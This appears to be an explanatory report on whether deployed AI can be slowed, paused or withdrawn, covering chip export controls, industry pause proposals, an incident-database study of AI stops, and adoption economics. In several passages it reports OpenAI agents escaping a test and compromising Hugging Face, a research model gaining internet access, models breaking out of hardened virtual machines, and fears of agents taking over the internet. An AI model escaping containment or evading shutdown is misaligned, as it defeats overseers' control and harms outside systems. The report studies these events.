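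The limit set by hardware also weakens over time, as chips improve and developers get similar performance from smaller models. In November another Chinese company, Z.AI, released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company said performs as well as models three to four times its size.

### Chips and the next model

The US government has concentrated on restricting chips, which are easier to control than files because each chip has to come from a factory and a large data centre is visible from space. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 added controls on chips and formally abolished an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

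The US already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), says the new rule is meant to stop them from getting around the restrictions this way. The Russian site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out in October, before the rule.

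Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic), or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres are counted together so that an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting work between sites. Suppliers now also need a licence to send chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries from which officials fear chips will be diverted to China, unless the buyer is American.

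A company needs far fewer than the threshold of 760 chips to run a copy of K3.1 Pro and far more to train a successor, so the rule does almost nothing to restrict the model already released. It is aimed at the training of the next model, and at any Chinese company that wants to serve a very large number of customers from abroad.

Data centres already supplying Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or they will "face future export restrictions". The US government cannot easily remove chips from a building in Malaysia, but it can threaten to withhold the next shipment. Some companies gave in before the rule existed. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) appeared alongside a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under US pressure.

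Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, in November and may now need until 2027. These accounts come from unnamed people, and the rule may not cut off all of Moonshot's overseas access.

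Z.AI's delay was caused partly by chips and partly by American companies becoming better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A White House official has accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. To the extent that open-weight developers rely on distillation, hosted-model providers can slow them down by cutting off the accounts they use.

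### Huawei's chips and smuggling

Whether chip controls can hold back the next Chinese model depends largely on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China but has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Comparing two sites could mislead if China had many more of them, but Huawei also lags in chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

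Huawei's chips are still good enough to run leading models. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced support for it on its Ascend 950 and Atlas A3 systems. In December DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. US export controls therefore can't stop China from using the models it has. Training takes many more chips working together, and there is less evidence of Huawei's progress in that area, although DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips.

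Smuggling also weakens the controls. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three American sources of China's recent progress: smuggled chips, rented chips, and the outputs of American models. Smugglers probably cannot replace the equivalent of a million rented H100s, but Chinese developers don't need that many to keep releasing models. The controls are much more likely to delay the next open-weight model than to prevent it. A delay helps governments more if they use the time, and rivalry between the two countries affects whether they will.

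### What remains after release

Nobody can take back the hacking ability that Moonshot published on November 4, but the harm it can do also depends on the software under attack. Moonshot tested the model on flaws that were already public, and an attack on such a flaw generally fails once the computer's owner has installed the patch. The company argues that open-weight models help defenders, since an organisation can use one to check old software that rarely gets a security review.

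But the model can also look for new flaws, and many owners install patches late or never. Once a model is released, governments have to rely more on making its targets harder to attack. They have more choices with the next model, which its developer can still test, filter, delay or withhold.

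## Competition and the 2026 proposals for a joint slowdown

A company that delays or withholds a model gives its rivals time to catch up. Fear of this underlies step 3 of the argument, that nobody will give up AI because it gives an advantage. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down, and two of the companies briefly did. Their experience gives some idea of how much restraint competition allows.

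### The argument from competition

The US senator Bernie Sanders has called for urgent action to "slow this thing down". *Bernie Sanders seems to be missing the point here*, a post by Worstall for the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, compares this to King Canute ordering back the tide. Worstall argues that everyone everywhere is racing to find out what AI can do, so neither Congress nor any international agreement can even slow the race. The post's main example is Chinese models, which Worstall says provide 90 to 95% of the output of American ones using much less energy.

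US officials also cite China. In a May 2025 interview, Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might keep developing it and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

Worstall's comparison is to a tide, which fines and treaties cannot affect. Vance, by contrast, is worried about what a rival would choose to do, which depends on what the rival expects to gain or lose. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes a similar point about companies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

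### Two firms and a penalty

Competition can push firms into something none of them wants. For example, two firms, A and B, might each have to decide whether to deploy a risky AI product or hold it back. The numbers represent how well each firm does, considering both profit and risk.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A deploys** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

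If B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. Deploying is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both deploy and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term for the AI companies' position in July.

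If a government imposes a fine of 1.5 on any firm that deploys, deploying alone yields 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back, and deploying alongside the other firm yields 0.5, less than the 1 from holding back. Both firms therefore hold back, and neither pays the fine. Any penalty above 1 has this effect. Competition explains why voluntary restraint tends to fail, but it is also a reason for a common rule, which is the opposite of step 5.

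But the rule has to cover both firms. If only A faces the fine, A holds back, B deploys, and A gets 1, less than the 2 it would have had without any rule. This is Vance's worry, and it is a good objection to a rule that leaves out a serious rival. A rival too far behind to take A's customers matters much less, so the rule does not need to cover every company in the world.

The result also depends on the payoffs. If deploying alone were dangerous enough to be worth only 2.5 rather than 4, each firm would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to hold back too. The firms would then need only a reliable way to check on each other, not a fine. Checking also helps when firms face the same choice repeatedly, since each can threaten to resume deployment if it catches the other cheating.

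The table covers only the firms. If the product is safe and useful, two firms that agree to withhold it are acting as a cartel, and their customers lose. This is a reason for a public authority to set the rule.

### The employees' statement and OpenAI's first pause

According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test in July 2026, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21. A week later, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune.

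The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it called for neither a stop nor a pause, and that it was based on the view that no company or country could slow things down alone. OpenAI endorsed the idea but said, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

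Three weeks later, OpenAI slowed down unilaterally. On August 18 it announced that it was pausing some of its frontier training and moving resources to safety work (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Axios put the length of the pause at two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy classes as critical.

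OpenAI soon released Astra anyway. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11 customers were using it so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. The August pause may have made later models safer, but it evidently did not stop OpenAI from selling the model it had warned about.

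### Amodei's plan and OpenAI's second pause

Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had told staff about a possible joint voluntary pause with rival companies. The next day, September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek an agreement that included authoritarian countries, to the extent that they could verify it.

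Amodei had two reasons for acting now. AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. The essay argues that slowing down for even a year or two would give researchers time to study models that have only now become capable enough for this research to be worthwhile. It also says that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

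The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day, and Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluators, according to Perez. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is also the easiest for a company to take alone, since evaluators need not slow it down. Evaluators could still make the later steps easier, because a company has more reason to slow down if someone trustworthy can confirm that its rivals are slowing down too. The second step may require the government's help even if all the companies are willing. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce.

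OpenAI's second pause came eight days later. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

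These two pauses show that a company will sometimes hold back alone. But they were short, and OpenAI had its own reasons for them, since a company whose models break into other firms' computers risks lawsuits and losing customers. They are much weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay while its rivals kept going.

### The proposals of November 30

Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He still asks for laws requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei, one of the industry's most prominent executives, therefore accepts a version of the argument's factual premise but draws nearly the opposite conclusion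 about regulation.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Amodei's proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and would let the government block training or releases. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The difference between 14 days and 60 is roughly what the two-firm example would predict, since Anthropic will accept a short wait by itself but wants a law before it accepts a longer one.

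OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could show that their safeguards were adequate, and the limits could rise over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

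Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures on a closely related measure, though companies rarely share such data, and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit. It describes a model after the first stage of training, when the model has learned from large amounts of text. It does not capture gains from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model gets better at tasks such as programming and science. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through more reinforcement learning, and a common rule works only if companies cannot continue the race in ways it does not measure. Kaplan also considered perplexity easy to game.

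Critics from different camps suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who defended the Fable 5 order, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin small ones. Karpf, who favours regulation, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Both have reason to be suspicious, but neither point shows that a common rule would fail. Applying the rule only to frontier models could address Sacks's worry about small custom models, though it would leave out small downloadable models that safety advocates also consider dangerous.

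### What governments have done

Governments have mostly responded with voluntary agreements. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarised its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Without a penalty, the accord barely changes the companies' incentives, although audits could help them verify one another's behaviour.

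The United States has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not commit either country to slowing down, but rivals who cannot tell each other about accidents are unlikely to agree on anything harder. Meanwhile, US chip controls are meant to slow Chinese developers without their consent. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were, in VandeHei and Allen's words, "no new laws, no real enforcement".

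Even if governments adopted all these proposals, AI products already in use could stay in use. Perez makes this point about the September plan, which addresses the pace of development but leaves open how to stop a system already running. Users kept access to ChatGPT during OpenAI's pauses. A development pause may even let deployment momentum build, because businesses can keep embedding existing models while AI developers wait to train new ones.

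### The Montreal Protocol

The best precedent for countries jointly withdrawing something in wide use is probably the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The most important of these were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts. CFCs were cheap, safe to handle and built into millions of products.

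Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in richer countries and 2010 in poorer ones. According to the UN Environment Programme, world CFC consumption fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

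The treaty changed incentives much as the fine does in the two-firm example. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not easily profit by refusing to join. Richer members also set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for phasing out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed early regulation but announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The company expected to sell the replacements, so its support was partly self-interested, as the AI companies' may be, but the treaty still worked.

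The withdrawal was gradual because the treaty restricted the production and trade of new CFCs but let existing equipment, such as refrigerators, run until it wore out. There was also cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

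### How far the comparison extends to AI

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas studies cases in which states held back from a technology that promised them an advantage, and argues that such restraint is more common than people tend to assume. An earlier article, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), draws a different lesson from nuclear weapons than Barnett and colleagues, who use them to show that useful technologies spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Maas concludes that arms races can be slowed or even averted, and that small groups of experts can help start the process. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could be such a group.

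Maas's cases mostly concern whether states build or acquire a weapon, so they are better evidence for a slowdown in development than for the withdrawal of a consumer product. The CFC case is closer to withdrawal, and parts of it apply to AI. Only a few companies can train frontier models, just as only a few made most of the world's CFCs. Governments could also deny the necessary chips to a country that stayed outside an agreement, much as countries outside the CFC treaty lost access to trade in CFCs.

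Other parts of the CFC analogy fit AI poorly. Scientists could detect illegal CFC production by measuring the atmosphere, but copying a model's weights leaves no such trace. By the late 1980s the evidence that CFCs damaged the ozone layer was strong, while experts still disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Replacements for CFCs also did the same jobs without most of the harm. A company that gives up one AI model can usually switch to another, but if the danger comes from highly capable AI in general, the other model may be just as dangerous. Armies also didn't expect better refrigerants to help them win wars, as they might with better AI. The analogy is therefore quite good for a particular model or use that has a safer substitute, but poor for frontier AI as a whole.

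Competition is also less of an obstacle to rules about products than to rules about development. A government can ban one use of AI for every company that sells in its country, including foreign ones, so no seller gains an advantage there. Companies that *use* AI may still suffer if they compete with firms abroad, as investors may have feared during Italy's ChatGPT block. How much they suffer depends on how much the banned tool improves their work and whether something permitted can replace it.

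## A study of 1,213 AI incidents

The cases described so far are well known because somebody tried to stop the AI, so they are poor evidence of how often anyone stops an AI system that does harm. Perez tried to measure this in *The Law of Stop*, using a public catalogue of AI incidents. Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents, but the study classed none of them as impossible to stop.

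### How the study classified incidents

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents, at least half of them from 2024 or later. Perez used 80 of them to develop a classification scheme and applied it to the other 1,400.

Two AI models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of classification. Each read a summary of the incident and up to eight reports about it, without seeing the other's answers. They had three questions to answer:

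- Was AI central to the harm? In 187 incidents it was not, and Perez dropped these, leaving 1,213.
- What, if anything, stopped the system?
- Could anything have stopped it, and if the means did not exist, was the missing element a technology or a legal authority?

The models also labelled how autonomous each system was and what kind of harm it caused. Where their labels differed, Perez either judged the case personally or applied rules. If the rules did not settle a case, Perez chose the label less favourable to the article's thesis, for example by counting a doubtful stop as a stop. Perez registered the rules publicly before applying them to all the incidents, but after looking at where the models' labels differed on 200 of them.

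### What stopped 241 of the systems

| What stopped the system | What the category covers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Company decision | A company or other private organisation withdrew or suspended the system | 76 |
| Agency order | A regulator or other government body ordered a stop | 58 |
| Court order | A judge ordered a stop | 41 |
| Platform cut-off | A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
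| Built-in technical stop | A mechanism inside the system halted it in real time | 32 |
| Nothing | The system kept running, or the harm ran its course | 972 |

Built-in kill switches were the least common way AI was stopped. In the other 209 cases, an institution decided to stop it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch in 2016 because it was producing racist and antisemitic posts. California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

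The figure of 972 depends on a strict definition of a stop, and more incidents would count as stopped under a looser one. An apology, an internal review, a lawsuit or a later software fix does not count, and neither does withdrawing a system once the harm is over. In 2016, for instance, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall knocked into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study records no stop. It does record one for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. That harm was also over by the time Uber acted, so it is hard to see why the study treats the two cases differently.

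### What was missing in the other 972

In 340 of the incidents in which the system was not stopped, somebody had a switch or a legal power to stop it but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but the means did not exist. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126.

The study defines impossible cases very narrowly, so its count of zero is less impressive than it sounds. The study counts a stop as possible even if engineers would have had to invent something to achieve it. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky, and the driver died. No system then available would have recognised the danger and stopped the car in time. A stop was therefore impossible for the people involved that day, but Perez classes the case as missing technology.

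What was missing varied greatly with the kind of harm and with how autonomous the system was.

| | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind of harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **Autonomy of the system** | | |
| Only returns an output | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

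Technology was the missing element in 80% of cases involving physical harm and 86% of those involving autonomous systems. This makes sense, since even a regulator with full authority over a car cannot step in during the second before it crashes. But 18 of the 51 physical-harm cases that lacked technology involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, and some of the groups are small, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction.

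Autonomous systems were nevertheless the most likely to be stopped: 32% were, compared with 23% of systems that assist a human decision and 18% of those that only return an output. Perez does not know whether institutions are warier of autonomous systems or the systems are more dangerous. Licensing may partly explain the difference, since driverless cars need permits and most software does not.

Only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political topic in unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither clearly shows a system trying to avoid shutdown. However, the database snapshot predates the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test in July 2026, and only a tenth of the incidents involved autonomous systems.

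### COMPAS, software that scores defendants

Perez's main example of missing legal authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score, from one to ten, the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime, and of a violent crime. The scores describe how people with similar histories have tended to behave, not how likely a particular defendant is to reoffend. Wisconsin's prison department adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012.

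*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported in May 2016 that such scores were biased against Black people. Less than two months later, Wisconsin's highest court ruled on Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The trial judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

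Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. An expert witness said judges did not know whether the program compared defendants with people from Wisconsin or from another state. The trial judge replied that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence and let judges keep using COMPAS within limits. Judges may not base a sentence on the score alone, and they must receive written warnings about the program's shortcomings, according to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016). The law professor Danielle Citron objected that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. If Citron is right, the warnings may have changed little.

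Perez classes COMPAS as a case in which AI was central to the harm and nothing stopped it. Stopping it would have been technically trivial, because officials could have left its scores out of their reports, and judges had sentenced people for centuries without them. Perez argues that the courts had made COMPAS part of their routine when no institution was responsible for reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it, and so classes the missing element as legal.

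That classification is open to question. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could have barred COMPAS from sentencing if it had found that the program violated defendants' rights, but it decided otherwise. One could equally say that the court had a way to stop COMPAS and chose not to use it, which would put the program among the 340 cases rather than the 506. Wisconsin did lack a body that would check the program without waiting for a prisoner to sue.

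Courts do sometimes end the use of such software. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that Arkansas used to set disabled people's hours of home care. The program cut many people's hours, and no one in the state could explain why. State officials resisted demands to drop it, and abandoned it after about three years, once a state court had invalidated it.

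### How far to trust the numbers

Claude and Codex agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of the 1,213 incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. These percentages make the coding look more reliable than it was. If two coders each answered "nothing" at random 80% of the time, they would both give that answer in 64% of incidents by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

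kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies chance agreement of about 63% ((0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46), and 0.32 for feasibility. On a widely used scale, 0.46 is moderate agreement and 0.32 is only fair, although kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

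Two models can also give the same wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and corrected five. These incidents were chosen because they were hard or serious, so the error rate across the whole study is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much.

The finding that nothing stopped most systems depends little on how the disputed cases were settled. Nothing stopped the system in 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically. If Perez had settled the disputed cases the other way, the overall share would have risen from 80% to about 86%.

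The split between law and technology is much less reliable. The models' labels differed in 273 of the 972 cases on whether a stop was available or merely possible. Either label would be reasonable when, for example, a company may be able to switch off its own system but nobody has the authority to make it do so. Deciding which element was missing required even finer judgement, and Perez has no agreement figure for it.

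One rule also had a large effect. It automatically classes deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms as a legal gap, because victims have no cross-border right to have it taken down. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases, and both models cited it in 249. Perez tested recoding 78 cases that the rule had settled after a disagreement, which lowers the legal share from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on how they are reclassified. Perez concedes that no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance, so a more sceptical reader could count all 249 cases as missing technology. Legal authority would then be the missing element in only 41% of the 632 cases.

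For these incidents, Perez thinks of a stop as removing a fake video. The program that made it could stay in use.

### Other counts of abandoned systems

The database contains only reported incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the underreporting of AI harms as systemic. Successful stops are especially likely to be missing, because a company that switches off a faulty system before it hurts anyone has little reason to tell a journalist. The true share of dangerous systems that are stopped could therefore be higher than 20%.

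Studies that use other definitions get different figures, but stops are a minority in all of them. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found 91 abandoned AI systems in a different catalogue of 2,109 entries, or about 4%. They searched only one field of each entry for words such as "withdrawal", and they left out systems that later came back, which would exclude ChatGPT's suspension in Italy. Of the 91 systems, 77 were already in use when they were abandoned. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to about two fifths of the cases, and complaints from users, experts or the press contributed to about half.

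In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used another AI model to classify the responses described in news reports from three catalogues, including the one Perez used. Between 20% and 25% of the incidents with a reported response involved restricting or withdrawing a system. The count is generous because it includes OpenAI's decision to have ChatGPT remind users to take breaks. But it relies on one article per incident, usually the first, so it would miss a regulator's order that came a year later.

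### Rare stops and failed attempts

The 241 stops, like the earlier cases, are evidence against the claim that nobody can stop AI in use. AI systems usually kept running after they had harmed someone, but this does not show that attempts to stop them fail, because the study's categories do not separate failed attempts from cases in which nobody tried.

Johnson and colleagues come closer to measuring attempts. They examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found that 24 had succeeded, some within hours and others after years. But they chose these campaigns for variety and good documentation, so 60% is not a general success rate.

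Not every harm called for a shutdown, either. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy, according to Popchanovska and colleagues. Compensation and a correction were probably a better response than taking the chatbot offline.

Where legal authority was missing, a legislature could supply it. A government that makes few rules for AI will create few powers to stop it, so more harmful systems will keep running, and people may then cite them as proof that AI cannot be stopped. To that extent, step 5 of the argument helps make step 4 look true. The number of incidents this applies to depends on how deepfakes are classified, which is disputed. The COMPAS ruling also shows that an institution with authority may decline to use it.

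The figures are much weaker evidence about stopping AI on a large scale. Perez does not report how heavily other people or businesses depended on the stopped systems. Microsoft withdrew Tay after a day, too soon for almost anyone to rely on it, and every other AI system kept running. Halting AI across an economy would switch off the substitutes at the same time, so we can learn little about it from 241 separate stops.

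## Whether hard-to-reverse adoption argues for restraint or for early caution

Economists have modelled how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful, and in their models irreversibility is usually a reason to adopt it more slowly. By contrast, step 5 of the argument is that governments should hold back if AI adoption is hard to undo once it has spread through an economy.

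### An AI tutor that schools may be unable to remove

Suppose a country is deciding whether to put an AI tutor in all its schools. There is an 80% chance that the tutor helps pupils, which would be worth $10 billion in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it damages their education, for a net loss of $50 billion in each period. If schools adopt it now, everyone will know by the end of the first period whether it helps or harms pupils.

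Adopting now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 in the first period. If schools can remove a harmful tutor, they use it in the second period only if it works, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 and makes the total 6. If they cannot remove it, the second period is also worth −2, and the total is −4.

The country could also wait. If research shows in the meantime whether the tutor works, schools adopt it in the second period only if it does, and waiting is worth 8. If nobody learns anything, adopting the tutor later is still a bad bet, so schools never adopt it and waiting is worth 0.

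| | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, and schools can remove the tutor | 6 |
| Adopt now, and schools cannot remove it | −4 |
| Wait, and research reveals the answer | 8 |
| Wait, and nobody learns anything | 0 |

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*. If research can reveal the answer, waiting is better than adopting now, but only slightly better if schools can remove the tutor later. If only use can reveal the answer, the country should adopt the tutor only if schools can remove it. In both cases, being unable to remove the tutor lowers the value of adopting now by 10.

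Irreversibility also lowers the risk that the country should accept. If the only way to learn whether a tutor is harmful is to use it, adopting one that schools can remove is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below about 29%. For a tutor that schools cannot remove, the limit is about 17%. The claim that nobody can withdraw AI is therefore a reason for governments to demand more evidence before adoption, although people who make that claim usually conclude the opposite.

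The case for early caution applies only to adoption that has not happened yet. If schools already have an AI tutor that nobody can remove, a rule against it achieves nothing. But developers keep releasing new models and companies keep finding new uses for them, so a government that holds back also gives up its influence over which models are released next and how they are used.

### When time reveals the harm

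The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". In that case, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

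Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one is reassuring. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls over time according to Bayes' rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss from a disaster:

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (D − N)/(ρ − G)]

Here O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and g and G are the rates at which the two technologies improve. D is the yearly damage the new technology would do after a disaster, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and ρ is society's discount rate. The term in brackets is the total loss over all later years if the sector could not switch back, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

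Irreversibility is the only reason for delay in the model, because η multiplies the whole right-hand side. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it outperformed the old one.

To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector is trapped. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one instead improves by 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60.

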